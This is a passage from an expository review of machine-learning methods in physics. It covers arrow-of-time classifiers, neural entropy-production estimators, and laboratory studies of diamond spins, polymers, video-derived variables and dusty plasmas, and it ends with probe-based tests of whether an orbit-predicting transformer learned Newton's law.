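| Changing field | 30 | 63% | 61% | – |
| Changing field | 50 | 58% | 57% | – |
| Changing coupling | 10 | 89% | 67% | 89% |
| Changing coupling | 30 | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| Changing coupling | 50 | 56% | 50% | 54% |

When the field changes, the work is again a weighted sum of the spins, and logistic regression nearly reaches the limit. When the coupling changes, the work depends on how many neighbouring spins agree. Like the energy in the magnet studies, it cannot be written as a weighted sum of single spins. At the two higher temperatures, logistic regression then does no better than guessing. At the lowest temperature it still reaches 67% accuracy, probably because the magnetization develops at different times in forward and backward recordings.

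The convolutional network has four small filters that scan neighbouring spins, so it can count the pairs that agree. Seif and colleagues worked out by hand the weights that let such a network give the exact answer at one temperature, using filters that cover just two spins at one moment. In training, networks with these filters usually got stuck before finding those weights, while networks whose filters covered two spins at two moments trained more easily.

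### Finding the quantity the network used

Seif and colleagues examined their trained networks in two ways. In one, which they call letting the network "dream", they kept the weights fixed and started with a recording that the network classified with a probability near 50%. They then altered its spins step by step to push the output towards 1 or 0, rounding the spins back to up or down after each change and allowing at most one flip per time step. The resulting recordings looked like real forward and backward ones.

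In the other test they replaced the individual spins with two candidate quantities, the magnetization and the number of agreeing neighbours minus the number of disagreeing ones, each summed over ten time steps, and trained logistic regression on both. When the field changed, the weights were large on the magnetization and close to zero on the neighbour difference, and the reverse was true when the coupling changed. The weights also agreed with the values they had calculated from the formula for work, and the accuracy was within one percentage point of the limit.

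The second test is good evidence about the networks it examined, because the score of a logistic regression is a formula that people can read. But these were new networks that only had to choose between two quantities the researchers had picked in advance, so the test does not show how the original convolutional network calculated its answer. The dreamed recordings are only indirect evidence about the networks trained on individual spins, since many different internal calculations could lead to similar pictures.

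### Discovery or consequence of the task

Seif and colleagues write that the algorithm "discovers the underlying thermodynamic mechanism", but the task itself determines what score a successful classifier must learn. A classifier that separates photographs of cats and dogs also ends up with the logarithm of the odds as its score. In the guessing game, those odds depend on the dissipated work because of the Crooks relation, which physicists already knew. The simulations met the relation's conditions by construction, since every run started in equilibrium and the rule for the random motion used a set temperature. Laboratory recordings, such as those of the diamond-spin experiment, are not guaranteed to meet these conditions.

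For any two sets of recordings, the average of the ideal score over the first set cannot be negative, so a positive average would not be evidence for the second law either.

The networks did have to learn a formula for the work. They received the particle's positions or the spins, without the energy function, the timetable or the free energy, and learned from labelled examples which features matter at which moment. Networks trained on simulated magnets similarly recovered the energy function from spins and temperature labels. The work formula is specific to one timetable, however, because the ideal weights depend on it. In the changing-field process, for instance, the ideal weight on each spin is proportional to the change in the field at that time step.

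One experiment came close to testing whether a network could learn a more general quantity. Seif and colleagues trained a single large network on both spin processes without labelling which process each recording came from, and it did not perform as well as networks trained on one process. They matched those networks only with a design that used their knowledge of the problem. One network estimated which process a recording came from, two specialised networks each gave a probability of "forward", and the final answer was the average of those two probabilities, weighted by the first network's estimate. The combined system therefore holds two separate formulas, joined by a structure the researchers supplied.

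### When the direction is obvious

The equality between score and dissipated work fails when forward and backward recordings are easy to tell apart. Seif and colleagues showed this with the changing field at low temperature. All the spins flip abruptly around the moment the field changes sign, but at different times in forward and backward recordings. Logistic regression classified every recording correctly, but the work calculated from its score differed from the true work. The largest weights were on the spins midway through the process, when their orientation alone is enough to tell whether a recording runs forward or backward.

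The training data could not have corrected this. At a dissipated work of 10 kT, only about one recording in 22,000 comes from the reverse process, and at 20 kT only one in 485 million. Seif and colleagues simulated 20,000 recordings at each temperature, which is too few to tell these two rates apart. Any score far above zero for forward recordings and far below zero for backward ones gives almost no error. If a weighted sum can separate the two groups completely, the error keeps falling as the weights grow, so the scale of the score depends on the penalty the researchers put on large weights.

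Only comparing the score with the work itself exposed the problem, and that requires knowing the work. The accuracy did not show it, and neither did the predicted probabilities, since the theoretical probabilities in this process are all practically 0 or 1, and so were the network's.

The failure matters because the second law is about large systems. In the earlier example, the fast compression of a mole of gas dissipates 0.8 kilojoules, about 2 × 10²³ kT at 300 kelvin. With that much dissipation, no collection of recordings would contain a misleading one, and a classifier could tell forward from backward by any visible difference. Seif and colleagues make a similar point about films of everyday events, which contain many clues to the direction of time. A classifier of whole recordings therefore has to learn the dissipated work only when that work is a few kT, in systems small enough for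 chance to make the direction uncertain.

### Entropy production, step by step

Shorter pieces of a recording are harder to classify, which makes them more informative. Many systems are driven steadily rather than on a schedule, like a molecular motor that burns fuel or a row of particles between a hot and a cold bath. Their average behaviour stays constant while they keep producing entropy. We can then compare how often each small step occurs with how often its reverse does.

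Suppose a particle hops around a ring of three sites and moves clockwise three times as often as anticlockwise. A clockwise hop produces entropy of k ln 3, or 1.10 k, and an anticlockwise hop produces −1.10 k. Since three quarters of the hops are clockwise, the average is 0.55 k per hop. If both directions were equally common, the entropy production would be zero and the ring would be in equilibrium.

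Counting works for three sites but not for a system with many continuous variables, which almost never repeats a state exactly. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2020), in *Learning entropy production via neural networks*, introduced a network for such cases, called NEEP (neural estimator for entropy production). The network h takes two consecutive states, and the estimate for the step from a to b is

s = h(a, b) − h(b, a).

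Swapping the two states reverses the sign of s, just as it reverses the sign of the true entropy production. The researchers built this property into the design, so the network does not have to learn it.

Training makes the average of s − e^(−s) over all recorded steps as large as possible. In the ring, where s is the estimate for a clockwise hop, this average is ¾(s − e^(−s)) + ¼(−s − e^s). It equals −1 when s is 0, −0.45 when s is 1.10 and −0.95 when s is 2, and the true value of 1.10 is the maximum. The general proof is short. Suppose a step has frequency f and its opposite has frequency r. At the maximum, a small change in s makes no difference, which requires

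f(1 + e^(−s)) = r(1 + e^s).

The bracket on the right equals e^s times the bracket on the left, so e^s = f/r and s = ln(f/r). This is both the entropy production in units of k and the ideal score of a classifier that judges single steps. The proof assumes that f and r stay constant throughout the recording, which is true in a steady state.

Kim and colleagues tested NEEP on a row of beads joined by springs, with each bead in a bath at a different temperature. For two beads whose baths differed tenfold in temperature, the estimates of entropy production for single steps matched the exact values with an R² of 0.993. For five beads the R² was 0.966, and for 64 and 128 beads the errors in the average rate exceeded 10%. The exact formula for two beads gives an entropy production of about 0.02 k per step, or about 200 k over a recording of 10,000 steps. A classifier trained on whole recordings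 would learn almost nothing about an amount that large, but single steps occur in both directions often enough for training.

### Steps that almost never reverse

Dividing a recording into steps doesn't help if a single step is nearly irreversible. Kim and colleagues' second test was a flashing ratchet, a model in which a particle hops among three sites while a sawtooth-shaped potential switches on and off. When the potential was up to 8 kT high, the estimates were accurate. Between 8 and 14 kT, the particle rarely climbed from the lowest site to the highest, and NEEP underestimated the entropy production. Above 14 kT, a recording of a million steps was more likely than not to contain no such climb, and the estimate diverged. With no climb recorded, r = 0 and s − e^(−s) keeps growing as s grows, so training increases s without limit.

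Kwon and Baek (2024), in *α-divergence improves the entropy production estimation via machine learning*, traced part of the trouble to the exponential in the objective. A rare step with an entropy production of −20 k contributes e²⁰, or 485 million, to the error, so a few such steps can dominate training. They proposed a family of objectives with an adjustable exponent α, where α = 0 is the original NEEP. The best choice was α = −0.5, which gives an error of 4(e^(−s/2) − 1) per step and reduces the rare step's contribution to about 88,000. The lowest average error is still at s = ln(f/r), so the change affects how reliably training reaches the answer but not the answer itself.

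They compared the objectives on two beads with a growing temperature difference, on a particle driven in circles, and on a particle pushed over a series of barriers. As the driving became stronger or the barriers higher, the original objective deteriorated most and α = −0.5 deteriorated least. But if the recording contains no reverse step, the new error also keeps falling as s grows.

Their tests also show a weakness of R² as a measure of success. For the particle on barriers, R² rose as the barriers grew, while the average squared error tended to stay the same or increase. Kwon and Baek explain that the estimates may be too high for steps with positive entropy production and too low for steps with negative entropy production, so the points lie along a line with the wrong slope. The slope for a learned entropy can depend on the choice of unit, but entropy production in units of k is a pure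 number determined by f/r, so a wrong slope here is an error.

### Estimators since then

Two groups extended these methods to processes that change with time. Otsubo, Manikandan and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating time-dependent entropy production from non-equilibrium trajectories*, showed that for very short steps the NEEP objective is also valid outside a steady state. They gave the network the time as an input, so it could be trained once for the whole process. In simulations of a particle in a trap of changing stiffness, the network tracked the entropy production along a single recording after training on 100,000 others. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Multidimensional entropic bound*, pointed out that neural estimators need a lot of computation for such processes and are inaccurate for particles with large inertia. Their method needs no training. It measures several currents,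 which are weighted averages of the system's movements, and uses linear algebra to find the combination that gives the highest lower limit on the entropy production.

Ji and colleagues returned to training the forward-or-backward classifier with cross-entropy. In their tests, it trained stably at high entropy production, where the NEEP objective became unstable, although the two objectives are equivalent for very short steps. They also use their method, LENS, to identify which variables carry the irreversibility. The network first reduces each state to a few numbers, and the score for a step can depend only on products of these numbers from before and after the step.

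Ji and colleagues varied how many numbers the network could keep for a row of 16 beads with four different temperature patterns. With two numbers, it captured 25% of the entropy production in one case, and the two numbers traced a steady circulation, which cannot occur in equilibrium. The first two directions from principal component analysis were less informative. For linear systems like this one, they proved that the learned numbers approximate the thermodynamic force driving the system, and that the error vanishes when there are as many numbers as beads. Repeated training runs gave the same variables, up to rotations within pairs.

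This goes further than estimating one known quantity, because the researchers did not specify which combinations of beads the network should keep. They leave open whether the variables are as reproducible in nonlinear systems. In one such test, a particle driven along a repeating track, LENS came within 3% of the true rate, but only after the researchers used their knowledge that the track repeats to add a sine function to the network. Linear networks without it failed at every strength of driving. Another test used simulated chemical waves that obey a deterministic equation. No step occurs in reverse there, so the true entropy production is infinite and the finite estimates depend on the size of the network. The estimates still dropped sharply where the waves became turbulent.

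Researchers now use such estimators as tools. *Free-Energy Differences from Nonequilibrium Fluctuations in High Dissipation* (2026) trains one network on forward recordings and another on reverse ones, estimates the entropy production at each moment from held-back recordings, and sums these estimates over the process.

In *CYNAR*, Baiesi and Di Terlizzi (2026) present one of the newest estimators, which calculates entropy production without a neural network. It uses how quickly each variable in a recording loses its correlation with its own past and with the other variables, and how steeply the density of visited states varies. The estimate can be slightly negative, so errors near equilibrium average out around zero, whereas methods that square the measured currents always err upwards there. It also stayed close to the true value when they added measurement noise half as large as the natural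 fluctuations. They compared it with only one current-based method and recommend testing it against machine-learning estimators, so it is not yet known which is better on the same data.

### Hidden variables

All the exact results assume that the recording contains every variable that matters. If some are missing, estimates based on the difference between forward and backward can be too low but, apart from statistical errors, not too high, because leaving out information never makes the direction easier to recognise.

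The loss is total if, for example, an observer of the three-site ring can record only whether the particle is at site 1. The number of hops in each absence from site 1 is independent of the others. Playing the record backwards only reverses the order of these absences, so the two directions cannot be told apart, however long the recording is. The estimated entropy production is therefore zero, while the true value is 0.55 k per hop.

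Some trace of time's direction usually remains when part of the system is hidden. Kim and colleagues hid whether the ratchet's potential was on or off and gave a recurrent network, which carries information along a sequence, up to 128 successive positions. The network's estimate of entropy production approached the theoretical value for infinitely long sequences, which is itself only a lower limit on the true entropy production. With a potential of 1 kT or less, the network had difficulty estimating even this limit, because each hop was almost as common as its reverse.

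The effect is large in a model of the hair bundle, a group of hair-like projections on sensory cells in the bullfrog's ear. Molecular motors make the bundle oscillate, and experiments record its position but not the state of the motors. Baiesi and Di Terlizzi calculate a total entropy production of about 7,000 k per second in their simulation. According to earlier work they summarise, the correlation method can recover about half of the total from the bundle's position alone when the bundle is most active. Estimates based on the difference between forward and backward recordings were about a thousand times smaller.

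The correlation method uses the correlation between a variable's present and past values, which is the same whether a recording is played forwards or backwards and so can't help a classifier tell the two apart. In equilibrium, this correlation falls fastest at first and then levels off. If its curve instead bends downwards at the start, something must be driving the system, and dividing the amount of bending by the initial rate of fall gives a lower limit on the entropy production.

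The inference depends on assumptions about the whole system, including its hidden part. Baiesi and Di Terlizzi assume that inertia is negligible, that the random noise has constant strength and no memory, and that the system is in a steady state. Inertia or noise with memory can change the start of the curve, and therefore the estimate.

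## Results from laboratory measurements

Researchers who simulate a system know which law a network should find, but those who measure a real one may not. Instruments make errors, important variables go unrecorded, and the expected law may be wrong. *Extracting Forces from Noisy Dynamics in Dusty Plasmas* (2022) noted that the performance of programs for inferring forces from motion had been reported only on labelled, simulated data. Even the fluid data on which Zhang and Xu tested their procedure came from fitted equations. Measurements are harder to learn from, but unlike data simulated from a textbook's equations, they can show that those equations are wrong.

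### Ten spins in a diamond

*Machine learning the arrow of time in solid-state spins* carries out the forward-or-backward guessing task on a real quantum system. The system's ten qubits are the spin of an electron at a defect in a diamond crystal and the spins of nine nearby carbon nuclei. To start the nuclei hotter than the electron, the researchers draw each starting state at random, giving the electron an 88% chance of state 1, which has the lower energy, and each nucleus an 88% chance of state 0, which has the higher energy.

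In each step, the electron exchanges energy with one nucleus after another, and the researchers then measure all ten spins. A forward record contains the starting state and the results of four steps, so it has ten rows and five columns of bits. The reverse process starts from the final states of forward runs and undoes the exchanges in the opposite order, again with measurements after each step. Reversing the order of its results gives a backward record. The researchers collected 45,000 records of each kind. In the forward records, energy flows from the nuclei to the electron, and the entropy rises and levels off. In the backward records, the energies and the entropy stay flat, because the entropy is already near its maximum when the reverse process starts.

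Measuring the spins destroys their state, so no spin went through four steps in a row. The researchers instead ran single steps, about 650,000 for the forward records, and joined them into four-step sequences where the result of one step matched the start of the next. This is equivalent to continuous runs if the apparatus behaves the same way every time and has no memory of earlier steps.

The researchers first used k-means clustering, which receives no labels. It places two centres among the records, assigns each record to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its records, and repeats the last two steps. The two clusters matched the forward and backward records with 90.6% accuracy. Clustering doesn't identify which cluster corresponds to the forward records, so the researchers had to use the labels to name them. A convolutional network trained on 72,000 labelled records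 reached about 92% accuracy on the other 18,000.

### Whether a simple count would do

The success of clustering suggests that the task is easy. Assigning a record to the nearer of two centres amounts to adding up its 50 bits with fixed weights and comparing the total with a threshold. The network did only about 1.5 percentage points better than this weighted sum.

Theory shows which bits matter. If the apparatus works perfectly, an exchange step turns state a into state b with the same probability as the reverse step turns b into a. These probabilities cancel when one compares the two processes, which leaves

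probability in forward process / probability in reverse process = p_start(first column) / p_end(last column),

where p_start and p_end are the probabilities of the states at the start and end of the forward process. The logarithm of this ratio is the entropy production in units of k. The best possible guess therefore ignores the three middle columns.

The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the accuracy. The exchanges move energy between spins but never change how many of the ten are in state 0. With the published starting temperatures, the entropy can therefore rise from 3.65 k to at most 4.88 k, whereas ten completely random spins would have 6.93 k. The average entropy production is thus at most 1.23 k, and Pinsker's inequality, which relates such averages to the best possible accuracy, gives a limit of 89%.

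The network's 92% accuracy is above this limit, so the apparatus must have departed from the ideal protocol in a way that made the records easier to tell apart. The most likely cause is readout errors. The researchers read each nucleus through the electron, whose readout is correct only 87.5% of the time, and such errors make the spins more random at every step. These imperfections probably raised the accuracy, although the researchers name experimental imperfections as one reason it fell short of 100%.

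If errors made the later states completely random, a simple rule would match the network: count how many spins in the first column have their more likely starting value, and classify the record as "forward" if at least eight of the ten do. This rule would be right for 89% of forward records and 95% of backward ones, or 92% overall. The researchers do not report trying such a count on their records. The first column of a forward record is also the starting state that they drew from the two temperatures, not a measurement.

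The network's accuracy fell to about 50% in a control that used simulated records. In the simulation, measuring the spins reveals their values without disturbing them, which no laboratory can do. Without disturbance, the reverse process retraces the forward one exactly and ends in the same ordered state. The two kinds of record then have the same statistics, including the first column, so every method would score 50%. The control is consistent with the theory that measurements create the irreversibility, but it doesn't show which feature of the laboratory records the network used. Retraining the network without the first column would be more informative.

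The researchers also trained a diffusion model, a network that turns random numbers into realistic data by removing noise in many small steps. They specified which direction to generate and produced 90,000 artificial records. The energies and entropies they computed from these records closely followed the measured ones. Like the Boltzmann machines of Torlai and Melko, the model reproduced the data well enough to calculate thermodynamic quantities from its output. It also scored 0.982 out of 1 on a measure of similarity, but that measure compares the spins one step at a time, so it does not test whether consecutive steps fit together.

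### Thermodynamics built for a polymer

In the diamond experiment the researchers chose the quantities to compute. *Constructing Custom Thermodynamics Using Deep Learning* (Chen, Soh and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a network to choose some of the macroscopic quantities and learn how they change. The system is a long polymer chain in a flow that pulls it straight. Some chains unfold quickly, while others with almost the same starting length take far longer.

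The learned law has a fixed form, based on a principle that Lars Onsager proposed for systems that lose energy to friction. If Z stands for the macroscopic coordinates, the principle says that Z moves downhill on a potential V:

rate of change of Z = −M × slope of V.

M acts as an inverse friction and can't be negative. If Z has a single coordinate, the slope of V is 3 and M is 2, then Z falls at a rate of 6 and V at a rate of 18. Chen and colleagues add a term W for motion that conserves V, like an orbit around a hill at constant height, and a random term for thermal noise. Neural networks supply V, M and W, and the way their outputs enter the equation guarantees that M is positive. Apart from the effect of noise, V therefore falls whatever the data contain, which makes this another law imposed by the architecture.

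Chen and colleagues chose the chain's extension along the flow as the first coordinate. The network constructed the others from the positions of the 300 beads in a simulated chain, using 610 simulated runs. The researchers tried totals of two, three and four coordinates and settled on three, because a fourth brought no clear improvement. They also give a geometrical argument that two would be too few.

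To interpret the two new coordinates, the researchers shifted the beads of a chain slightly in the direction that changed each coordinate the most. For one coordinate, this changed the distance between the chain's ends along the flow. For the other, it changed how folded the chain was, which they measured by whether both ends lay on the same side of the chain's centre. Across all the training data, the coordinates correlated strongly with these two quantities. In these coordinates, V has two low points, at the fully stretched chain and its mirror image, and two saddle points, at folded chains. Chains that unfold slowly get stuck near a saddle point, which explains the uneven unfolding. In further simulations, they made a folded chain unfold faster by switching off the flow and restarting it once random motion had carried the chain in the direction that leads away from the saddle point.

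The motion does not fully determine V, the generalised free energy. In one dimension, a slope of 3 with an M of 2 produces the same motion as a slope of 2 with an M of 3. The motion determines where V is flat, and so where the stable and folded states lie, but not how high the hills between them are. In an equilibrium system, the strength of the noise would determine these heights, since it depends on M and the temperature, but the model fits the noise separately. Models trained on smaller sets of runs also showed no clear saddle point. The researchers applied the method to a simulated epidemic as well, where V has no connection with heat, so "thermodynamics" in the title refers to the mathematical form of the law.

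Chen and colleagues tested the model on DNA from a virus, which they stretched with an electric field in a small fluid channel and filmed with a fluorescence microscope. They calculated the coordinates of two molecules that looked alike at first. The coordinates differed slightly, and the model correctly predicted that the molecules would take different times to stretch. People could tell the two apart only much later.

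This is a limited test. The network's formula for the coordinates needs the position of every bead, but the images gave reliable positions only for the two ends and the centre of the molecule. The researchers therefore substituted end-to-end distance and foldedness, with scaling factors taken partly from the simulation. They also chose the molecules from their recordings afterwards, as examples of a "folded" and a "dumbbell" shape. Earlier experiments had shown that folded molecules stretch more slowly.

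A second check concerned fully stretched molecules. The learned V implies that their extension and end-to-end distance fluctuate together, and two sets of DNA measurements agreed with this. These two lengths are nearly equal in a straight chain, so almost any model would predict the same. Chen and colleagues describe the experimental agreement as qualitative.

### Variables from video

The polymer network received the position of every bead, so the researchers had already decided what to measure. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) points out that most discovery methods also start from known variables, an approach that fails for unfamiliar systems. Chen, Huang and colleagues at Columbia University started from video instead in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021).

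Each video frame contains 49,152 numbers, although two are enough to describe a swinging pendulum. The first network receives two consecutive frames and predicts the next two, passing everything through a layer of 64 or 8,192 latent variables. The researchers then estimate the number of independent directions in which the latent variables vary. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours inside if the points lie along a line, quadruples it if they lie on a surface, and multiplies it by eight if they fill a solid. The growth rate therefore gives the number of variables, and a second network compresses the latent variables to that number.

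A double pendulum, which has one arm hanging from another, can be described by four variables, two angles and two speeds. According to Columbia Engineering (2022), the program gave 4.7. Chen and colleagues round such estimates to the nearest even number, an assumption taken from mechanics, where positions and velocities come in pairs. This turns 4.7 into 4, whereas ordinary rounding would have given 5. The program returned 8 variables each for a lava lamp and an inflatable figure waving in an air stream, and 24 for a fire. Nobody knows the right answers for these, so the researchers could say only that the ranking looked sensible.

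The variables were harder to interpret. For the double pendulum, two of the four variables loosely matched the angles of the arms. The team compared the other two with speeds, energies and combinations of known quantities, and found no good match. The variables still contained this information in some form. A small extra network, trained on 30% of the data with labels, estimated the angles from the four variables to within about 10 degrees and the speeds to within about 90 and 130 degrees per second. This network is a probe, so its results support only the weakest meaning of "recovered".

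The predictions are some evidence that the four variables are useful. When the researchers fed predicted frames back in as input, models with 64 or 8,192 latent variables soon produced blurred or empty images of the double pendulum. Passing the prediction through the four variables kept the pendulum visible, because such a compact description can't drift into states that the pendulum never occupies.

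Each time the team restarted the program, it found the same number of variables but a different set. Columbia presented this under the headline "Alternative Physics", and Hod Lipson, one of the researchers, took it as a sign that the choices physicists have made may not be perfect. A simpler explanation is that nothing in the training favours one invertible transformation of the variables over another, so each random start ends with a different set. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) narrows the choice by requiring the variables to change smoothly over time, and it rounds the estimated number of variables to the nearest whole number.

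### Forces in a dusty plasma

In *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023) at Emory University designed a network in which each part stands for something known, which makes it easier for physicists to interpret. Its results did not match a standard theory. They studied a dusty plasma, an ionised gas with small charged particles floating in it. They suspended 9 to 18 plastic spheres, each about a hundredth of a millimetre wide, in argon plasma and tracked them in three dimensions with a moving sheet of laser light. Ions stream down past each sphere and gather beneath it in a positively charged wake, which attracts other spheres. Two spheres at different heights can therefore exert unequal forces on each other.

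The model assumes Newton's second law and calculates each sphere's horizontal acceleration as the sum of contributions from the other spheres, the surroundings, and a drag proportional to its speed. A separate neural network learns each contribution, using only the inputs that could affect it. For instance, the network for the forces between spheres receives their horizontal distance, heights and sizes but not their location in the chamber. Nobody had measured the sizes of the individual spheres during a run, so the researchers used each sphere's average height instead, since heavier ones float lower. According to Emory University's *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in Dusty Plasma* (2025), the team needed more than a year of weekly discussions to find this structure.

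On held-back data from five experiments, the model accounted for 99.1% to 99.6% of the variation in acceleration. In the university's statement, one of the physicists says they can describe the forces with more than 99% accuracy. This overstates the result, because the figure covers only the total acceleration. Yu and colleagues point out that the three contributions could be individually wrong and still add up correctly.

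The researchers estimated every sphere's mass in two ways. An established formula gives a sphere's diameter, and so its mass, from the drag. The forces between spheres give a separate estimate, because two spheres at the same height repel each other with equal force, so the heavier one accelerates less. In one pair the accelerations differed by a factor of 2.6, so the masses did too. The two estimates agreed well across all five experiments. The researchers set the overall scale using a group of spheres whose diameter the manufacturer had specified.

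The relation between the spheres' electric charge and their mass was unexpected. According to the standard theory, spheres at the same height carry charge in proportion to their diameter, and so to their mass to the power 1/3, but the fitted powers ranged from 0.30 to 0.80. Doubling the mass raises the charge by 26% at a power of 1/3 and by 74% at 0.80. The power grew with the gas pressure, though this trend rests on few points because the five experiments covered only three pressures, from 0.75 to 1.20 pascals. Yu and colleagues did not determine the cause. Existing theory predicts that collisions between ions and gas atoms, the natural explanation, push the power below 1/3.

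To check whether their method had produced the deviation, the researchers simulated spheres that had wakes and whose charges followed the 1/3 rule. The method recovered the simulated masses and charges accurately, so they conclude that the deviation is probably real. This simulation is a better control than the diamond experiment's because it keeps the complications of the laboratory and changes only the rule in dispute.

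A second disagreement with theory is less certain. It concerns the screening length, the distance over which the plasma hides a particle's charge. Physicists commonly assume that this length depends on the plasma alone, but the fits needed a different length for each pair of spheres, varying almost threefold and increasing with size. However, the formula that defines the length treats the spheres as bare charges and leaves out the wakes, and the fits showed systematic errors. In the simulation, the wakes shortened the fitted length by 35%. Yu and colleagues say that wakes can create an apparent dependence on size, and they cite an earlier experiment that reported the same trend. The university's statement, however, presents the result as correcting a wrong assumption.

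Theorists had already predicted the unequal forces, but the model describes them in more detail than before. In a separate conference abstract, Yu and Burton report that the model fails when the force between two particles depends on others nearby, because it adds up forces between pairs.

The charge result is therefore the best candidate for new physics among these studies. The researchers did not build it into the model, and it differs from the textbook value. The university says that experiments verified the findings, but the checks in the paper rely on the same recordings, the manufacturer's figures for the spheres' sizes and the simulation. A stronger test would measure the charges of individual spheres without using the model, preferably in another laboratory.

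### How the four compare

| Study | What the researchers assumed | What the model found | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond spins | Two kinds of record, one with an ordered start | About 92% of records classified correctly | None in the laboratory; simulated control |
| Polymer | Onsager's form of law; extension as first coordinate | End-to-end distance and foldedness | A few DNA molecules, using substitutes for the learned coordinates |
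| Video | Few variables, even in number | Four for a double pendulum, two of them unexplained | Known answers for simple systems only |
| Dusty plasma | Newton's second law, forces between pairs, drag proportional to speed | Charge grows with mass to a power of 0.30 to 0.80 | Two estimates of mass; manufacturer's sizes; simulated control |

The dusty-plasma researchers built in more physics than the Columbia team, yet their result is easier to test. Their assumptions gave each learned function a physical meaning and units but still allowed the charges to differ from theory. The Columbia team's four video variables have no physical meaning or units, so an experimenter would not know what to measure to disprove them. The polymer model falls between the two. Its coordinates correspond to lengths that a microscope can measure, but its design prevents V from rising on average, so no measurement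 of DNA could have shown such a rise.

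## Tests of whether an accurate network holds the law

The polymer and video networks had narrow layers that gave researchers a few numbers to study. Most accurate networks have no such layer, so researchers need other ways to test whether the accuracy comes from the law behind the data. They have mainly used planetary motion, because the law is known. Under Newton's law, the gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

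### What a probe can show

The usual method is a linear probe, here a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer, fitted to the known force while the network's weights stay fixed. If the probe also predicts the force on new orbits, the force can be read from that layer. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) explains that a layer cannot add information about the input, but can make that information easier to extract with a simple formula.

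A probe may be able to read a quantity from a network even if that quantity plays no part in the network's answer. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) demonstrates this with a tiny network that adds three numbers. Its middle layer holds the sum of the first two numbers, the sum of all three, and a copy of the third. For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, these are 7, 12 and 5. The network's last step multiplies the 7 and the 5 by zero and outputs the 12. A probe still reads the 7 perfectly, which wrongly suggests that the network first adds 3 and 4 and then adds 5. In larger networks, as *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) points out, a quantity may be readable only because it correlates with others that the network does use.

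For thermodynamic quantities, the problem remains even when energy and volume vary separately in the data. Suppose a layer in a network trained on a two-dimensional gas holds ln u and ln v, the logarithms of the energy and the area per particle. If the gas is dilute, the entropy per particle is k(ln u + ln v) plus a constant, the logarithm of the pressure is ln u − ln v, and the logarithm of the temperature is ln u plus a constant. A linear probe would recover all three perfectly, along with countless other weighted sums that have no name, so its accuracy could not show which of them, if any, the network uses.

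According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a probe's low accuracy can mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to read it. A probe that uses a small network instead of a weighted sum can read more, but it may learn from the labels to calculate the quantity itself.

### Retraining on small datasets

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test a network without looking inside it, using a method they call an inductive bias probe. They retrain the network on a few examples of a new task and study how it extends them to new cases. Many functions fit a small dataset, so the function a learner settles on reveals its inductive bias. A physicist who knows Newton's law would use masses and distances to extend a handful of measured forces, and a network that holds the law should do the same.

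The simplest example is a walker who starts at the left end of a line of five positions. At each step the walker moves left, moves right or stays, and a network learns to predict the next move from long records of moves. The postulated law is that only the walker's current position matters. To test for it, the researchers assign 0 or 1 to each position at random and label each of 100 records with the value of the walker's final position. They retrain a copy of the network on these records and have it label new ones. They do this 100 times, each time starting from the original network with a new random assignment.

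The records "right, left, right" and "stay, right" both end at the second position. If the network relies on position, every retrained copy should give both records the same label, whatever that label is. Records that end at different positions should often get different labels. Vafa and colleagues score these two properties separately, with 1 for perfect and 0 for uninformative, because a network that gave every record the same label would score perfectly on the first and fail the second.

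The next move that each network rated most likely was always legal. Yet a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored only 0.48 for treating equal positions alike and 0.68 for telling different ones apart. The best network, an older recurrent design, scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same two measures. In tests with the board game Othello, retrained networks tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves. One network, retrained to output the board, often got it wrong in a way that left the legal moves unchanged. Predicting the next move does not require the whole board, and the networks seem to have kept only the information necessary for that prediction.

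### An accurate model of orbits

For the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million sequences, each of up to ten planets orbiting a star. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that a position became a pair of symbols. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion symbols to predict the next ones. On new solar systems, the predictions had an R² above 0.9999. The mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast in which the planets stay where they are.

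The postulated state consists of the masses, relative position and relative velocity, which determine the later motion under Newton's laws. The researchers built 100 small datasets whose outputs were weighted sums of these quantities, and retrained a copy of the transformer on each. For comparison, they trained an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. The retrained transformers often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for nearly identical ones.

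Next they retrained the transformer to output the force, using the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system and the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions were poor. The oracle predicted the force well from the same labels by averaging the forces at the two most similar labelled states, so the labels were enough for a learner that had the right variables.

Finally, they retrained the transformer on about 10,000 solar systems to predict the strength of the force, then ran symbolic regression on its predictions for each of five samples of test data, which they call galaxies. In the formulas, m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ the star's mass and r the distance between them.

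| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. The same search found Newton's law in the oracle's predictions for every sample, so the method could find it. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. The evidence that it lacks Newton's law is stronger than the evidence that it has five others, because one retrained network made all the predictions. That network computes a single function, so the five formulas may be five bad fits to it.

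The test of the force's strength also depends on the planet's mass, which the orbits hardly reveal. The simulated planets do not pull on one another and are far lighter than their star, so a heavy planet and a light one follow the same path, although the force on the heavy one is greater. The oracle received the masses, but the transformer did not. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by adding two labelled points from every test orbit to the training data. The solar-system test avoids it because they scaled the forces in each orbit to a maximum of 1, which removes the planet's mass. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses affect the motion. It did no better, and the search returned m₁e^(−r).

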